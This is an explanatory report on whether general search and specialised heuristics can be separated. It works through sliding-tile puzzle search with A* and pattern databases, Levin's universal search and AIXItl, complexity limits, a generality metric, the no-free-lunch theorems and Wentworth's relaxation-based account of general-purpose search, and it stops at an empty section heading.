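# General problem-solving and specialised heuristics: whether they can be separated and how a system combines them

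## The claim and the terms it uses

Researchers in psychology and artificial intelligence (AI) use two abilities, general problem-solving and specialised heuristics, to explain how people and programs solve problems. General problem-solving means using methods that would work on almost any problem. A specialised heuristic is a quick rule or estimate that works for one kind of problem, such as a doctor's sense of which rash is serious or a chess player's reluctance to leave a knight at the edge of the board. According to one common account of intelligence, a capable mind has both, and each makes up for what the other lacks. Whether this account is right, and whether the two can be separated, depends a good deal on what the terms mean. Most of them can be defined using a children's puzzle.

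### Searching a sliding-tile puzzle

The sliding-tile puzzle is a square frame of numbered tiles with one square empty. The player slides neighbouring tiles into the gap, one at a time, until the numbers are in order. The 8-puzzle has a 3×3 frame, the 15-puzzle a 4×4 frame and the 24-puzzle a 5×5 frame. In *When is psychology research useful in artificial intelligence?*, Hélie and Pizlo describe such problems using terms from Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research. A problem has states (here, arrangements of the tiles) and operators that lead from one state to another (here, slides). Solving it means finding a path from the starting state to a goal state.

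A computer can solve the sliding-tile puzzle given only the rules for moving tiles and a description of the finished arrangement. It lists every arrangement one move from the start, then every arrangement two moves away, and so on until it reaches the finished one. This procedure, breadth-first search, is an example of *general search*, which tries out possibilities using only a statement of the problem and a test for success. The method isn't specific to tiles, so the same program could search for the way out of a maze if given different rules and a different test.

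The difficulty is the number of arrangements. A frame with n squares allows n! (n × (n − 1) × … × 1), but Korf and Schultze (2005) note in *Large-Scale Parallel Breadth-First Search* that half of these have no solution. The counts below are therefore n!/2, shown with the time a computer would need to visit every arrangement at a million a second.

| Puzzle | Squares in the frame | Reachable arrangements | Time to visit them all |
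|---|---|---|---|
| 8-puzzle | 9 | 181,440 | 0.2 seconds |
| 15-puzzle | 16 | about 1.05 × 10^13 | about 121 days |
| 24-puzzle | 25 | about 7.8 × 10^24 | about 2.5 × 10^11 years |

The last entry is nearly eighteen times the age of the universe. The 15-puzzle is closer to the limit of what is feasible. Korf and Schultze completed the first breadth-first search of its entire state space, using up to 1.4 terabytes of disk.

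"Larger" needs a unit here because *problem size* can mean the number of states to search, the number of steps in the solution or the length of the input, and these grow at very different rates. Going from the 15-puzzle to the 24-puzzle adds nine squares to the input. The shortest solutions get about twice as long. They average roughly 53 moves for the 15-puzzle, and *Additive Pattern Database Heuristics* (Felner, Korf and Hanan, 2004) reports lengths of 95 to 114 moves for ten random 24-puzzles. The number of states grows by a factor of about 740 billion, so a method whose effort follows the number of states can be hopeless on a puzzle with only nine more squares.

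### Guiding the search with an estimate

People solving the puzzle by hand can, for example, count the tiles that are out of place and prefer moves that lower the count, rather than list arrangements. A finer measure, usually called Manhattan distance, adds up each tile's distance from its home square, counted along rows and columns. If tile 1 belongs in the top-left corner of an 8-puzzle and sits in the bottom-right one, it adds 1 to the first measure and 4 to the second. Since each move slides one tile by one square, the Manhattan distance can never exceed the number of moves still to make.

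A standard algorithm for using such an estimate is A* ("A star"). For each arrangement it has reached, A* adds the number of moves made so far to the estimate of the moves remaining, and it continues from the arrangement with the lowest total. It leaves arrangements that seem far from the solution until later and never gets to most of them, so it can stop long before it has visited every arrangement. If the estimate is never too high, the solution it finds is a shortest one.

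*Solving Problems by Searching*, a chapter of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook, gives results averaged over 100 8-puzzles at each solution length. On puzzles 24 moves from the goal, A* generated an average of 39,135 arrangements with the misplaced-tile count as its heuristic and 1,641 with Manhattan distance. Even if none of the 1,641 was a repeat, they make up less than one per cent of all possible arrangements.

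The savings are larger on the 15-puzzle. Felner and colleagues ran 1,000 random instances with IDA*, a relative of A* that uses far less memory. With Manhattan distance, the program generated an average of about 401 million arrangements per puzzle, at most one in 26,000 of those possible, and took 53 seconds on a 500-megahertz computer. They then replaced Manhattan distance with a *pattern database*. They split the fifteen tiles into a group of seven and a group of eight. For every set of positions each group could occupy, they computed in advance the fewest moves the group's own tiles must make to reach their goal positions. The estimate for an arrangement is the sum of one table entry for each group. Unlike Manhattan distance, it accounts for tiles in the same group getting in each other's way. The average fell to 36,710 arrangements and 28 milliseconds, but the tables took up more than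 half a gigabyte of memory.

All of these estimates are heuristics. In this report, a *heuristic* is a fast rule or estimate that works because of regularities in a particular kind of problem. (Other writers use the word more widely, for any rule of thumb that steers a search.) Misplaced tiles and Manhattan distance each give the exact number of moves needed to solve an easier version of the puzzle with some rule left out, a technique called *problem relaxation*. They are useful only because of how sliding-tile puzzles work. The pattern database is narrower still, since it works for only one finished arrangement; a player who wanted the numbers in a different order would have to compute a new one. For Rubik's Cube, Korf had to build different tables, one for the corner pieces and two for the edges.

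A good heuristic also doesn't remove the limit on problem size. Korf and Taylor (1996), in *Finding Optimal Solutions to the Twenty-Four Puzzle*, were the first to find shortest solutions to random 24-puzzles, and they observed that larger problems need stronger heuristics. Felner and colleagues used a pattern database with four groups of six tiles, and took between 24 minutes and 44 days to solve each of their ten 24-puzzles. They could not solve random 35-puzzles.

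Bömer, Koltermann and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Prompt-Augmentation for Efficient LLM-Based Heuristic Design for A\* Search*, had language models write heuristics for 20×20 puzzles, which are too big for pattern databases. A model writes a heuristic as program code, A\* tries it on ten training puzzles, and the model uses the better candidates to write the next round. The best heuristic solved all ten training puzzles and seven of ten new ones, within ten minutes each. Two human-designed heuristics each solved five training puzzles and six new ones. On the new puzzles, the machine-written heuristic therefore solved only one more, but it was also more than ten times faster on those it solved. A 20×20 frame has more than 10^868 arrangements, but the solutions were fairly short. The experimenters made the puzzles with 200 random moves, so none needed more than 200 moves to solve.

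### The three parts of the claim

With these terms in hand, the account of intelligence in question comes to three statements:

1. General methods can attack almost any problem, but only while it is small.
2. Heuristics reach large problems, but only problems of familiar kinds.
3. Capable systems hold both, and turn one into the other.

The sliding-tile puzzle fits all three. Breadth-first search solves the 8-puzzle easily but is impractical on the 24-puzzle. With Manhattan distance a program solves a typical 15-puzzle in about a minute, and with the stronger estimates from a pattern database it can solve 24-puzzles too, but both estimates apply only to sliding tiles. The pattern database is also a clear case of turning general search into a specialised heuristic. Its entries come from a breadth-first search that runs backwards from the finished frame and tracks only some of the tiles. This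 search runs once, in advance, on a part of the puzzle small enough for it to handle, and the program then gets its estimates by fast lookup.

A puzzle that researchers chose for its tidiness is weak evidence about minds in general, but Hélie and Pizlo describe a human case that looks similar. The travelling salesperson problem asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Twenty cities allow about 6 × 10^16 different tours, far more than anyone could inspect, yet people draw a near-optimal tour in about a minute, and one through sixty cities in about three. Hélie and Pizlo favour the explanation that people group nearby cities into clusters, order the clusters, and then work out the route within each one. This depends on the cities lying on something like a flat map, and people struggle when the distances don't behave like distances on a map. The case therefore fits the second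 statement, since people can solve a wide range of problems, but only within a familiar kind. One qualification is that people produce a good tour, while the original problem asks for the best one.

The three-part claim falls between two rival views. *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts at one end of a spectrum the hypothesis that a single class of algorithms could efficiently handle every kind of real-world problem. If that were so, the first statement would be false. At the opposite end is the view that there is no general part, only a very large stock of specialised rules. A forum comment headed *Per reductionism, nothing should be fundamentally incomprehensible or fundamentally beyond reckoning* also takes a middle position, that the algorithm for general intelligence is useful only on top of a complicated model of the world and a suite of heuristics.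 It argues that if one simple algorithm solved a wide variety of problems efficiently, people would have found it by now, and the same code would be running in calculators, sorting routines and image recognition. That seems right, but it counts only against a simple and efficient universal method and leaves open a complicated one that nobody has yet written down.

### From the General Problem Solver to expert systems

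AI research tried general problem-solving first. In the late 1950s Newell, Simon and J. C. Shaw wrote the General Problem Solver (GPS), which Geffner, in *Heuristics, Planning and Cognition*, counts as the first AI planner and one of the first AI programs. It worked by *means-ends analysis*. The program compared the current state with the goal, picked a difference between them, and looked for an operator that would reduce it. If the operator's preconditions did not yet hold, meeting them became a subgoal, which the program pursued in the same way. According to the online *A History of AI*, GPS easily solved the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one.

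GPS did not prove to be a general problem solver, for two reasons. First, *A History of AI* stresses that many problems are hard to state in the form GPS needed, with a definite goal and a measurable gap between the current state and that goal. Second, GPS did not scale. Geffner argues that domain-independent solvers do not scale up without some inference to inform the search, because there are too many alternatives and only a few lead to the goal. GPS used the differences between the current state and the goal to direct its search, but they gave it little guidance on large problems. Only the scaling failure bears on the claim that general methods work only on small problems, since a general method cannot solve a problem that nobody can state, whatever its size.

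The field next built mostly narrow systems. Serpico and Frixione describe them as highly specialised, able to behave intelligently in limited domains but unable to adapt when the context changes. Many were *expert systems*, programs that held a large body of facts and rules of thumb taken from human specialists. Lenat (1982), in *The Nature of Heuristics*, reports that their builders credited the programs' performance to this knowledge and that, in their experience, the details of how a program chose among its rules mattered little. Lenat quotes the slogan of Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of such systems: "In the knowledge lies the power." Newell and Simon had placed nearly the opposite emphasis in 1976, calling search the essence of heuristic problem solving.

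Lenat called heuristics "compiled hindsight". A rule that would have helped in past situations will probably help in similar ones, as long as the world is regular enough and does not change too fast. He also noted that experts asked for their rules of thumb in interviews usually deny having any, or produce only a small fraction of them, so getting their knowledge into the machine became a bottleneck.

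The builders' testimony is limited evidence, because they had put most of their effort into the knowledge and their systems covered narrow domains, where one would expect performance to depend mostly on knowledge. Whether a small general component was still indispensable is a different question, and answering it requires deciding what it would mean for that component to be separate from the knowledge.

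### What "separable" could mean

People who disagree about whether general problem-solving is separate from specialised heuristics may well mean different things by "separate". The weakest meaning is that the two are *distinguishable*, so an observer can tell whether a given step or piece of behaviour is search or heuristic. A stronger meaning is that they are *removable*, so someone could take out either one and the other would still work. The third is that they are *independently buildable*, so an engineer, or evolution, could make one without ever having made the other.

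A* with Manhattan distance does well on all of these, which is partly why it is a clear example. The estimate is one function in the program and the search is the rest. If the estimate is set to zero everywhere, A* becomes a general search that still solves the 8-puzzle. Removing the search has a worse effect, because a player who always makes the move with the lowest Manhattan distance will sometimes alternate between two arrangements forever. The two parts can also be built separately, since Bömer and colleagues could replace one heuristic with another without changing their A* code.

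A pattern database is as distinguishable and removable as Manhattan distance, but an engineer who can write the search without the database still needs some search to fill the database in. If most of the heuristics in a capable mind were made this way, general problem-solving and specialised heuristics might look quite separate in an adult and still be impossible to build separately.

Systems that learn by training may lack even that degree of separation. *orthogonality is expensive*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises beren's argument about agents that learn directly from reward without building a model of their world. Such agents learn what to do, or how good each situation is, without neatly separating a world model, goals and a planner. This makes them less general, because behaviour that suits one reward can do very badly under another. Beren argues that developers favour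 them anyway because the heavy computation happens once, during training, and the trained agent then needs little computation to run. The argument is about separating a planner from its goals, which is not quite the same as separating search from heuristics, but the pressure to save computation would seem to apply to both.

Each meaning also needs its own kind of evidence. Test scores that vary independently, or a record of someone's reasoning, can show that two functions are distinguishable. Showing that they are removable requires damaging or disabling one and measuring what the other can still do. The only really convincing way to show that the general part is independently buildable would be to build it without the heuristics and see how large a problem it can solve.

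## What general search costs as problems grow

The 24-puzzle has about 740 billion times as many states as the 15-puzzle. Growth like this appears whenever a problem consists of a series of choices and a program has to try the combinations.

### Looking several steps ahead

If each step offers b choices, there are b possible first steps, b × b sequences of two steps, and b^d sequences of d steps. A program that evaluates where every sequence leads therefore needs about b^d evaluations to look d steps ahead. The shorter sequences add little to this total. With ten choices at each step, there are about a ninth as many shorter sequences as sequences of d steps.

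By the same formula, N evaluations can search to a depth of log N / log b. With ten choices at each step, a billion evaluations (10^9) reach nine steps, and a computer a hundred times faster reaches eleven. A chess player has roughly 35 legal moves in a typical position, so a billion evaluations cover only five moves, counting both players' moves, and the faster computer covers seven. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, remarks that a chess program using brute-force lookahead plays very poorly if it has only a reasonable amount of time.

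Narrowing the choices helps far more than extra speed. If a rule could discard all but three of the 35 moves, the original billion evaluations would reach 18 moves ahead instead of five. But the rule must never discard the best move.

The formula can also overstate how much search is needed, because different sequences may lead to the same position. According to *God numbers for Graphs, Games and Groups* (2026), the hardest 8-puzzles take 31 slides to solve. There are more than 10^13 sequences of 31 slides, but they lead to at most 181,440 arrangements, and a program that records the arrangements it has visited needs to explore each one only once. This isn't enough for the 24-puzzle, which has too many arrangements to visit.

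### Searching through programs

Lookahead still requires someone to define the moves. In 1973 the mathematician Leonid Levin described a more general method, *universal search*, which tries computer programs instead of moves. It needs only a programming language and a quick way to check a proposed solution.

Schaul and Schmidhuber, in *Towards Practical Universal Search*, set the method out in phases. In phase k, the computer takes every program of up to k bits and runs each for 2^(k−l) steps, where l is that program's length in bits. If some program produces a solution that passes the check, the search stops. Otherwise it moves on to phase k + 1, where every program gets twice as long. A program of l bits therefore gets a share of the time proportional to 2^−l, and each extra bit halves the share. (No program may be the beginning of another, which keeps the shares from adding up to more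 than one.)

A three-bit program that needs four steps to solve a problem gets one step in phase 3, two in phase 4 and four in phase 5, where it succeeds. The five phases together take at most 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 62 steps. In general, if the solving program is l bits long, the total is within a small factor of 2^l times the program's own running time.

For a 20-bit program, the factor 2^l is about 10^6. If the program takes one second to solve the problem, universal search takes about 12 days. For a 100-bit program, the factor is about 10^30, and one second becomes 4 × 10^22 years. A hundred bits would store only twelve letters of ordinary text.

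*The program is still there* (2026) describes a single number that captures this cost, called *Levin complexity* or Kt. It is the program's length in bits plus the logarithm (to base 2) of its running time, for whichever program makes the sum smallest. Universal search takes about 2^Kt steps. On a computer that runs a billion steps a second, the one-second, 20-bit program has a sum of about 20 + 30 = 50, and 2^50 steps at that speed take about 13 days. (The extra day comes from rounding the logarithm up to 30.)

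The factor 2^l depends on the length l of the program that solves the problem, not on the length of the input. The same short program can sort a list of ten entries or ten million, and the factor for finding it by universal search is the same in both cases. So "general methods work only on small problems" is true of universal search only if "small" means that a short, fast program solves the problem, even if the input and the solution are long.

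Schmidhuber's *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* describes a relative of universal search that reuses earlier solutions. The method found a single program that solves the Tower of Hanoi for any number of discs. Schmidhuber tested the program on up to 30 discs, where the shortest solution takes more than a billion moves. The search took a few days on a personal computer, after about a third of a day spent on a simpler task that also involved recursion. However, Schmidhuber had supplied a language with instructions for recursion and for handling the puzzle, which made the program much shorter than it would otherwise have been.

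Schaul and Schmidhuber treat the trade-off between generality and speed as unavoidable, since a more general language slows the search more. The way to reduce the slowdown is to give short codes to instructions that suit the problems at hand. In their own experiment, the language contained little more than two existing programs for solving logic problems, so the search had almost nothing left to discover. It was never more than three times slower than the better of the two programs.

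Universal search also depends on having a quick test for success, and many tasks don't come with one. An agent that acts in an unfamiliar environment may learn only much later whether an action was wise. Hutter's AIXItl extends the idea to such agents. Its starting point is AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent that no computer can run exactly. AIXItl considers only programs of at most l bits that respond within t steps, and works as follows:

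1. It goes through every possible proof up to a fixed length and keeps the programs that provably never overestimate the reward they can expect.
2. It discards any program longer than l bits.
3. At each decision, it runs all the remaining programs for up to t steps. Each one proposes an action and estimates the future reward.
4. It takes the action with the highest estimate, observes the result and repeats the third step.

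Hutter proved that AIXItl does at least as well as any program within the limits, provided that the program has a short enough proof of validity and that performance is judged by the programs' own estimates. The proof search replaces the quick test, but it makes AIXItl even slower than universal search. Each decision takes about 2^l × t steps, and the one-off proof search takes about p² × 2^p steps, where p is the maximum proof length in bits. With p = 1,000, the proof search takes about 10^307 steps. Hutter concedes that a direct implementation would work, at best, in toy environments. He recommends building in special-purpose algorithms from the start to reduce the computation.

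Hutter also devised a search algorithm that replaces the factor 2^l with a factor of at most five. But it too has to search through proofs, and Schmidhuber notes that this adds a fixed amount of computation that may be huge. He cites Levin's point that a number like 2^500 is finite in theory but not in practice.

### What NP-hardness rules out

A cleverer method might need less computation than these, and complexity theory studies whether one can exist. A method runs in *polynomial time* if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube. The class *NP* contains the yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check the evidence for a "yes" in polynomial time. A problem is *NP-hard* if a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time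 method, but nobody has proved it.

How hard the sliding-tile puzzle is depends on whether the solution must be the shortest. Finding a shortest solution is NP-hard for boards of any size. Finding a solution of any length is much easier, and a rule-based procedure described in *Improvements in Sub-optimal Solving of the $(N^2-1)$-Puzzle via Joint Relocation of Pebbles* (2016) does it in time proportional to at most n³, where n is the number of squares along one side.

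NP-hardness concerns methods that solve every instance of a problem exactly, including the worst cases, and how their running time grows as the input gets longer without limit. It doesn't determine how long any particular puzzle will take, and a problem can be NP-hard even if most of the instances people meet are easy.

Many other problems have fast exact procedures. Twenty names can be ordered in about 2.4 × 10^18 ways, too many to try one by one, but a standard sorting method needs fewer than 90 comparisons. The number of comparisons grows roughly as n log n for n names. The following table compares the problem sizes that are feasible at different growth rates, ignoring constant factors.

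| Task and how its size is counted | Cost | Size reached with 10^9 steps | Size reached with 10^11 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting a list (entries) | n log₂ n | about 40 million | about 3.2 billion |
| Finding some sliding-tile solution (squares along one side) | n³ | 1,000 | 4,641 |
| Lookahead with 2 choices (steps) | 2^d | 29 | 36 |
| Lookahead with 10 choices (steps) | 10^d | 9 | 11 |
| Lookahead with 35 choices (steps) | 35^d | 5 | 7 |

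Sorting doesn't fit neatly into the three-part claim. It handles very large inputs with no loss of accuracy, so it is neither a general search nor the kind of rough estimate people usually mean by a heuristic. It partly fits the second statement, because a sorting method can only sort.

Some NP-hard problems can be solved in time that grows exponentially only with one quantity, which may be small even when the input is large. Suppose a database of 10,000 records contains pairs that contradict each other, and someone wants to remove every contradiction by deleting at most ten records. There are about 2.7 × 10^33 ways to choose ten records. A better method picks any contradictory pair. At least one of the two records must go, so the method tries deleting each in turn, and after each deletion it does the same with a remaining contradictory pair. With two choices at each of at most ten deletions,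 it considers at most 2^10 = 1,024 combinations.

This is the b^d formula again, with b = 2 and d equal to the number of deletions allowed. More records make each step slower but do not change the number of combinations. If a hundred deletions were allowed, there could be 10^30 combinations. Problems like this are *fixed-parameter tractable*, meaning that the explosive part of the running time depends only on one chosen quantity, the parameter, and the rest is polynomial in the input's length. A search can therefore handle a very large problem if the parameter is small, but somebody has to find a suitable parameter first.

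### Whether approximate answers are enough

In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern disputes the argument that AI systems can't do much better than people because both face the same hard problems. Gwern objects to drawing practical conclusions from results about exact, worst-case answers, and lists several ways around the difficulty, such as accepting good average performance, exploiting special features of the input, or changing the problem itself. The most relevant one here is to accept an answer slightly worse than the best.

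The travelling salesperson problem is Gwern's best evidence. It is NP-hard, yet researchers have found exact shortest tours for instances with up to 85,900 cities. By 2007 they had also found a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world that was within 0.0474 per cent of the shortest possible, a negligible difference for anyone planning a delivery route.

The sliding-tile puzzle gives more mixed support, because the difficulty of approximating a shortest solution depends on how one measures the error. *Playing Games with Algorithms* reports a polynomial-time method that always finds a solution within a fixed multiple of the shortest length. But guaranteeing a solution that is at most a fixed number of slides longer than the shortest is NP-hard.

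How close a fast method can get to the best solution also depends on regularities in the problem. In the travelling salesperson problem, polynomial-time methods can get within any chosen percentage of the shortest tour if the cities lie on a flat map. With arbitrary distances between cities, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a tour within even a fixed multiple of the shortest length, unless P = NP. The tours that people draw quickly also depend on the cities lying on a flat map.

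For some problems, an approximate answer is useless. For example, a decryption key with one wrong digit doesn't decrypt the message. Someone could break a common form of encryption by finding the two prime factors of a very large number, but Hutter says that no practical amount of setup time would let AIXItl find them.

Gwern is therefore right about many problems of scheduling, routing and design, where a nearly optimal answer is nearly as good as the best one. The claim is weaker for codes and proofs, which are either right or wrong. A reply in the LessWrong discussion *Complexity no bar to AI* sensibly suggests judging difficulty by how much computation an approximate answer takes on average, instead of how much an exact answer takes in the worst case.

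Approximation does little to help general search, even where it works. Specialised programs that researchers refined over decades set the travelling salesperson records, and they would not help with a sliding-tile puzzle. Gwern's own list includes giving up generality for speed. The examples show that large problems can often be solved in practice, as the second part of the claim would lead us to expect, but they don't show that a general method can solve them.

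### Measuring generality up to a level of difficulty

Calling a method "general for small problems" requires a measure of generality that doesn't simply reward solving harder problems. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) propose one in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric*. They separate an agent's *capability*, roughly how hard a task it can solve, from its *generality*, how evenly it solves all the tasks up to that difficulty.

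Hernández-Orallo (2019), in *AI Generality and Spearman’s Law of Diminishing Returns*, explains why an agent's generality can't be measured by how little its scores vary from task to task. When each task is simply passed or failed, the variance depends only on the proportion passed. Two agents with the same average are therefore rated equally general, even though one may have solved all the easy tasks and the other a random selection.

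The 2021 metric begins by giving each task a difficulty, h. Let ψ(h) be the proportion of tasks at difficulty h that the agent solves. The metric then uses three formulas:

- capability = ∫ψ(h) dh, the area under the curve of success against difficulty
- spread = √(2M − capability²), where M = ∫h·ψ(h) dh
- generality = 1 / spread

M is larger when more of the agent's successes come on hard tasks. For a given capability, the spread is zero if the agent solves every task up to some difficulty and no harder ones. The three invented agents below face tasks with difficulties from 0 to 10, and each solves half of them.

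| Agent | Capability | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves every task up to difficulty 5 and none above | 5 | 0 | infinite |
| Solves half the tasks at every difficulty | 5 | 5 | 0.2 |
| Solves only the tasks above difficulty 5 | 5 | about 7.1 | about 0.14 |

The first agent, which can solve any kind of task that isn't too hard, is the nearest formal counterpart to "general for small problems". If difficulty is measured by Levin complexity (Kt), universal search behaves almost exactly like this agent. With a budget of 2^50 steps, it solves roughly the tasks whose Kt is at most 50. It is almost perfectly general, but doubling its budget raises its capability by only one unit.

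In one test, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues asked 48 people and 12 computer programs to continue or complete series of letters, and used Levin complexity to measure how difficult each series was. Two programs built around regular arithmetic steps had high capability but were less general than most of the people. They solved some difficult series that followed their pattern but failed on simple ones that followed another. This is what one would expect of a specialised heuristic, although all the tasks came from one narrow family.

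The results depend on how difficulty is measured. The researchers also compared 419 programs that sort iris flowers into species. With one measure of how hard each flower was to classify, more capable programs tended to be less general (a correlation of −0.32). With another, the correlation was slightly positive, at 0.11. Levin complexity is less arbitrary, but it is hard to calculate, and its value depends partly on the programming language.

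The metric also depends only on which tasks an agent solves. An agent with a separate heuristic for every kind of task, each reliable up to the same difficulty, would score the same as one that solved them all by general search.

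## Why heuristics are specialised, and whether one procedure could supply them all

We can't distinguish a collection of heuristics from a single general method by test scores alone, so we also need to ask where the heuristics come from. Each heuristic works because of regularities in a particular kind of problem, which suggests that every kind needs its own. Some theorems from the 1990s also seem to prove that no single method could do well on all problems.

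### The no-free-lunch theorems

Suppose an unknown rule labels each of four photographs "yes" or "no", and a learner sees three of the labels and has to predict the fourth. Of the 16 ways to label four photographs, exactly two fit the three visible labels, and those two disagree about the fourth. If all 16 are equally likely, every method of prediction is right half the time, so studying the first three photographs gives no advantage over tossing a coin.

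David Wolpert proved in 1996 that this holds for any number of examples. All learners score 50 per cent on examples they haven't seen when their scores are averaged over every possible way of assigning two labels, with equal weight on each. The following year he and William Macready published a similar result for search. Any two search methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem, again with equal weights. If every square metre of a landscape has a random height, unrelated to its neighbours, walking uphill doesn't help find the highest point, because the heights already seen carry no information about the rest. Computer scientists call these results *no-free-lunch theorems*.

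Taken at face value, the no free lunch theorems mean that any heuristic that does better on some problems does correspondingly worse on others. Engineers often cite them to justify designing a special method for each problem. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that this is a mistake, because the theorems depend on weighting all problems equally and real problems are not all equally likely.

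Their argument uses *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given piece of data. Unlike Levin complexity, it ignores how long the program takes to run. A short program can print a million zeros, but a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. Fewer than one string in a million can be shortened by 21 bits or more. So if every possible dataset gets equal weight, almost all the weight goes to datasets with no pattern to learn.

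Goldblum and colleagues use compression to prove a no-free-lunch theorem of their own. A model that predicts labels well also compresses them, since one can store the model and a list of corrections in place of the labels. Random labels can't be compressed, so no model of limited size can predict many of them much better than chance. On a hundred million random labels, a model that takes a million bits to describe could save only about a hundredth of a bit per label. But for most of the real tables and image collections they tried, the researchers compressed the labels to well below the size that random labels would need.

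They also found that methods built for one field work in others. They turned each row of tables, such as records of airline delays, into a small image with one pixel per column, and trained convolutional networks, a design intended for photographs, to predict an outcome from these images. The networks did well, even though neighbouring pixels had no special connection. The language model GPT-3 gave exponentially lower probabilities to number sequences that needed longer formulas. (The sequence 0, 3, 8, 15 has a short one, n(n + 2), with n counted from zero.) Even untrained language models, whose weights are random, tended to produce simple, repetitive sequences. The researchers conclude that networks and real data share a bias towards simplicity, which lets one learner work in many fields. However, the evidence has a selection effect, since people mostly collect datasets that they expect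 to be able to learn from.

Even if different problems need different models, a procedure could choose between them automatically. Goldblum and colleagues consider one that tests 100 million models on 20,000 held-back examples and keeps the best. With more than 99 per cent probability, that model's error rate on new examples would be within 3.4 percentage points of its rate on those 20,000. The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of models. But someone would have to supply and train all the models, and the researchers call the procedure impractical.

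The theorems still show that every learner needs assumptions. It has to favour some patterns over others, and it will do badly in a world that lacks the patterns it favours. But the theorems don't show that chess and chemistry need different assumptions.

Limits on computation better explain why heuristics are specialised. The rules of chess fit on a page, so a short program could produce a table of the best move in every position by playing out every possible game. The table therefore has very low Kolmogorov complexity, but no computer could finish running the program. A chess player's heuristics avoid that computation by using facts about chess, and those facts are no help with chemistry. Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge a related limit in transformers, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer does a bounded amount of computation for each input, which rules out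 many short algorithms that would generalise well.

Even if a general mind is possible, a specialised one that is equally hard to build could be more powerful. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a forum post, gives an invented example in which minds have social, spatial and scientific ability, each scored up to 100. A mind's power is the product of the three scores, so a low score in any one greatly reduces it. Suppose that minds with scores of (10, 10, 10), (20, 20, 5) and (100, 5, 5) are equally hard to build. Their powers are 1,000, 2,000 and 2,500, so the most lopsided mind is the most powerful. Combining a social and a spatial specialist may not help either. If the result scored only (21, 21, 5), its power would be 2,205, which is still below 2,500. The example shows only that specialists could be more powerful. One commenter countered that people learned chemical engineering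 and programming long before evolution could have produced a specialist in either.

### Making a heuristic by dropping a rule

Heuristics can be specialised even if the way of making them isn't. Problem relaxation, which drops some of a problem's constraints, is the best-understood example. In the sliding-tile puzzle, a tile may move from one square to another if two conditions hold:

- the squares are next to each other
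- the destination is empty.

Dropping the second condition lets tiles slide through one another. Each tile can then move directly to its goal square, so the length of the shortest solution is the sum of the tiles' distances from their goal squares. This sum is the Manhattan distance, and it can be derived by dropping the condition, so nobody has to invent it. Dropping other conditions gives other estimates. The table applies them to an 8-puzzle that is finished except for its top row, which reads 2, 3, 1 instead of 1, 2, 3.

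| Condition dropped | What tiles can now do | Estimated moves |
|---|---|---|
| The destination is empty | Slide through one another | 4 |
| The squares are next to each other | Jump into the gap from anywhere | 4 |
| Both | Jump to any square | 3 |

The last row is the count of misplaced tiles. All three estimates are too low. The gap starts in the bottom-right corner, and four moves can only take it up to the top row and straight back, which leaves every tile where it started.

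Relaxation can never give an estimate that is too high. Any sequence of moves that solves the real puzzle is also legal in the relaxed one, so the shortest relaxed solution is at most as long as the shortest real one. An estimate that is never too high is what A* needs to guarantee a shortest solution. A* ranks each arrangement n by the total

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the number of moves made so far and h(n) is the estimate, and it stops when a finished arrangement has the lowest f.

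To see why the guarantee holds, suppose the shortest solution takes 20 moves and A* is about to accept one that takes 22. Some arrangement on the 20-move path must still be waiting, with the path up to it already explored. Its g plus the true number of moves remaining is 20. Since h is no higher than the true number, its f is at most 20, and A* would have chosen it before the solution with an f of 22. An estimate that is too high breaks the guarantee. If the waiting arrangement were 18 moves from the start and two from the goal, but h put the remaining distance at five, its f would be 23 and A* would accept the longer solution. (The guarantee also requires A* to update g whenever it finds a shorter route to an arrangement.)

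### Wentworth's case for a general source of heuristics

In *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (2022), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth builds a theory of general problem-solving on relaxation. He starts by asking how people in varied jobs manage decently at tasks they have never done before, given that efficient search needs heuristics and heuristics are specialised. He suggests that people have general methods for producing heuristics, and that the heuristics themselves carry over from one goal to another.

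His everyday example of relaxation is a trip to the grocery store. The shopper needs a free hour, a nearby shop, petrol in the car and a way to get frozen food home before it melts. The shopper first considers only the free hour, which leaves a few slots in the calendar, and then brings back the other constraints one at a time. The same steps work in a maze, where ignoring the walls leaves a straight line to the exit, whose length is a useful estimate of the real distance.

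They do require someone to have already stated the problem as a list of constraints. Leon Lang, commenting on the post, doubted that "relax the problem" is a clear instruction, since the solver must already represent the problem in a way that shows what can be relaxed. With k constraints, there are also 2^k combinations of constraints to keep, and most give a problem that is either as hard as the original or too easy to be informative. The method doesn't seem to cover a doctor's sense of which rash is serious, because that sense comes from having seen many rashes, and there is no list of rules to delete one from. Relaxation therefore shows that a general source of heuristics is possible for well-defined problems, which is roughly what Wentworth claims when he calls it an existence proof.

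Wentworth also suggests that heuristics depend more on the environment than on the goal. For someone with little free time, choosing a time slot first is a good way to plan a meeting, a holiday or a workout. Straight-line distance helps in planning road trips between almost any two cities. He thinks this is because an environment has stable constraints, such as physical laws, human laws and a person's limited money, and the same few tend to get in the way of many goals.

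The sliding-tile heuristics partly support this, since Manhattan distance works for any finished arrangement but a pattern database works for only one. The travelling salesperson problem offers a stronger counterexample. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) cites a finding that people who draw short tours well do very badly when asked for the longest tour through the same cities, worse than an extremely simple rule of going to the farthest city each time. Wentworth's pattern thus seems to hold for goals of a similar type, such as reaching one city rather than another, and to fail when the goal is reversed.

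### Whether training favours a compact search

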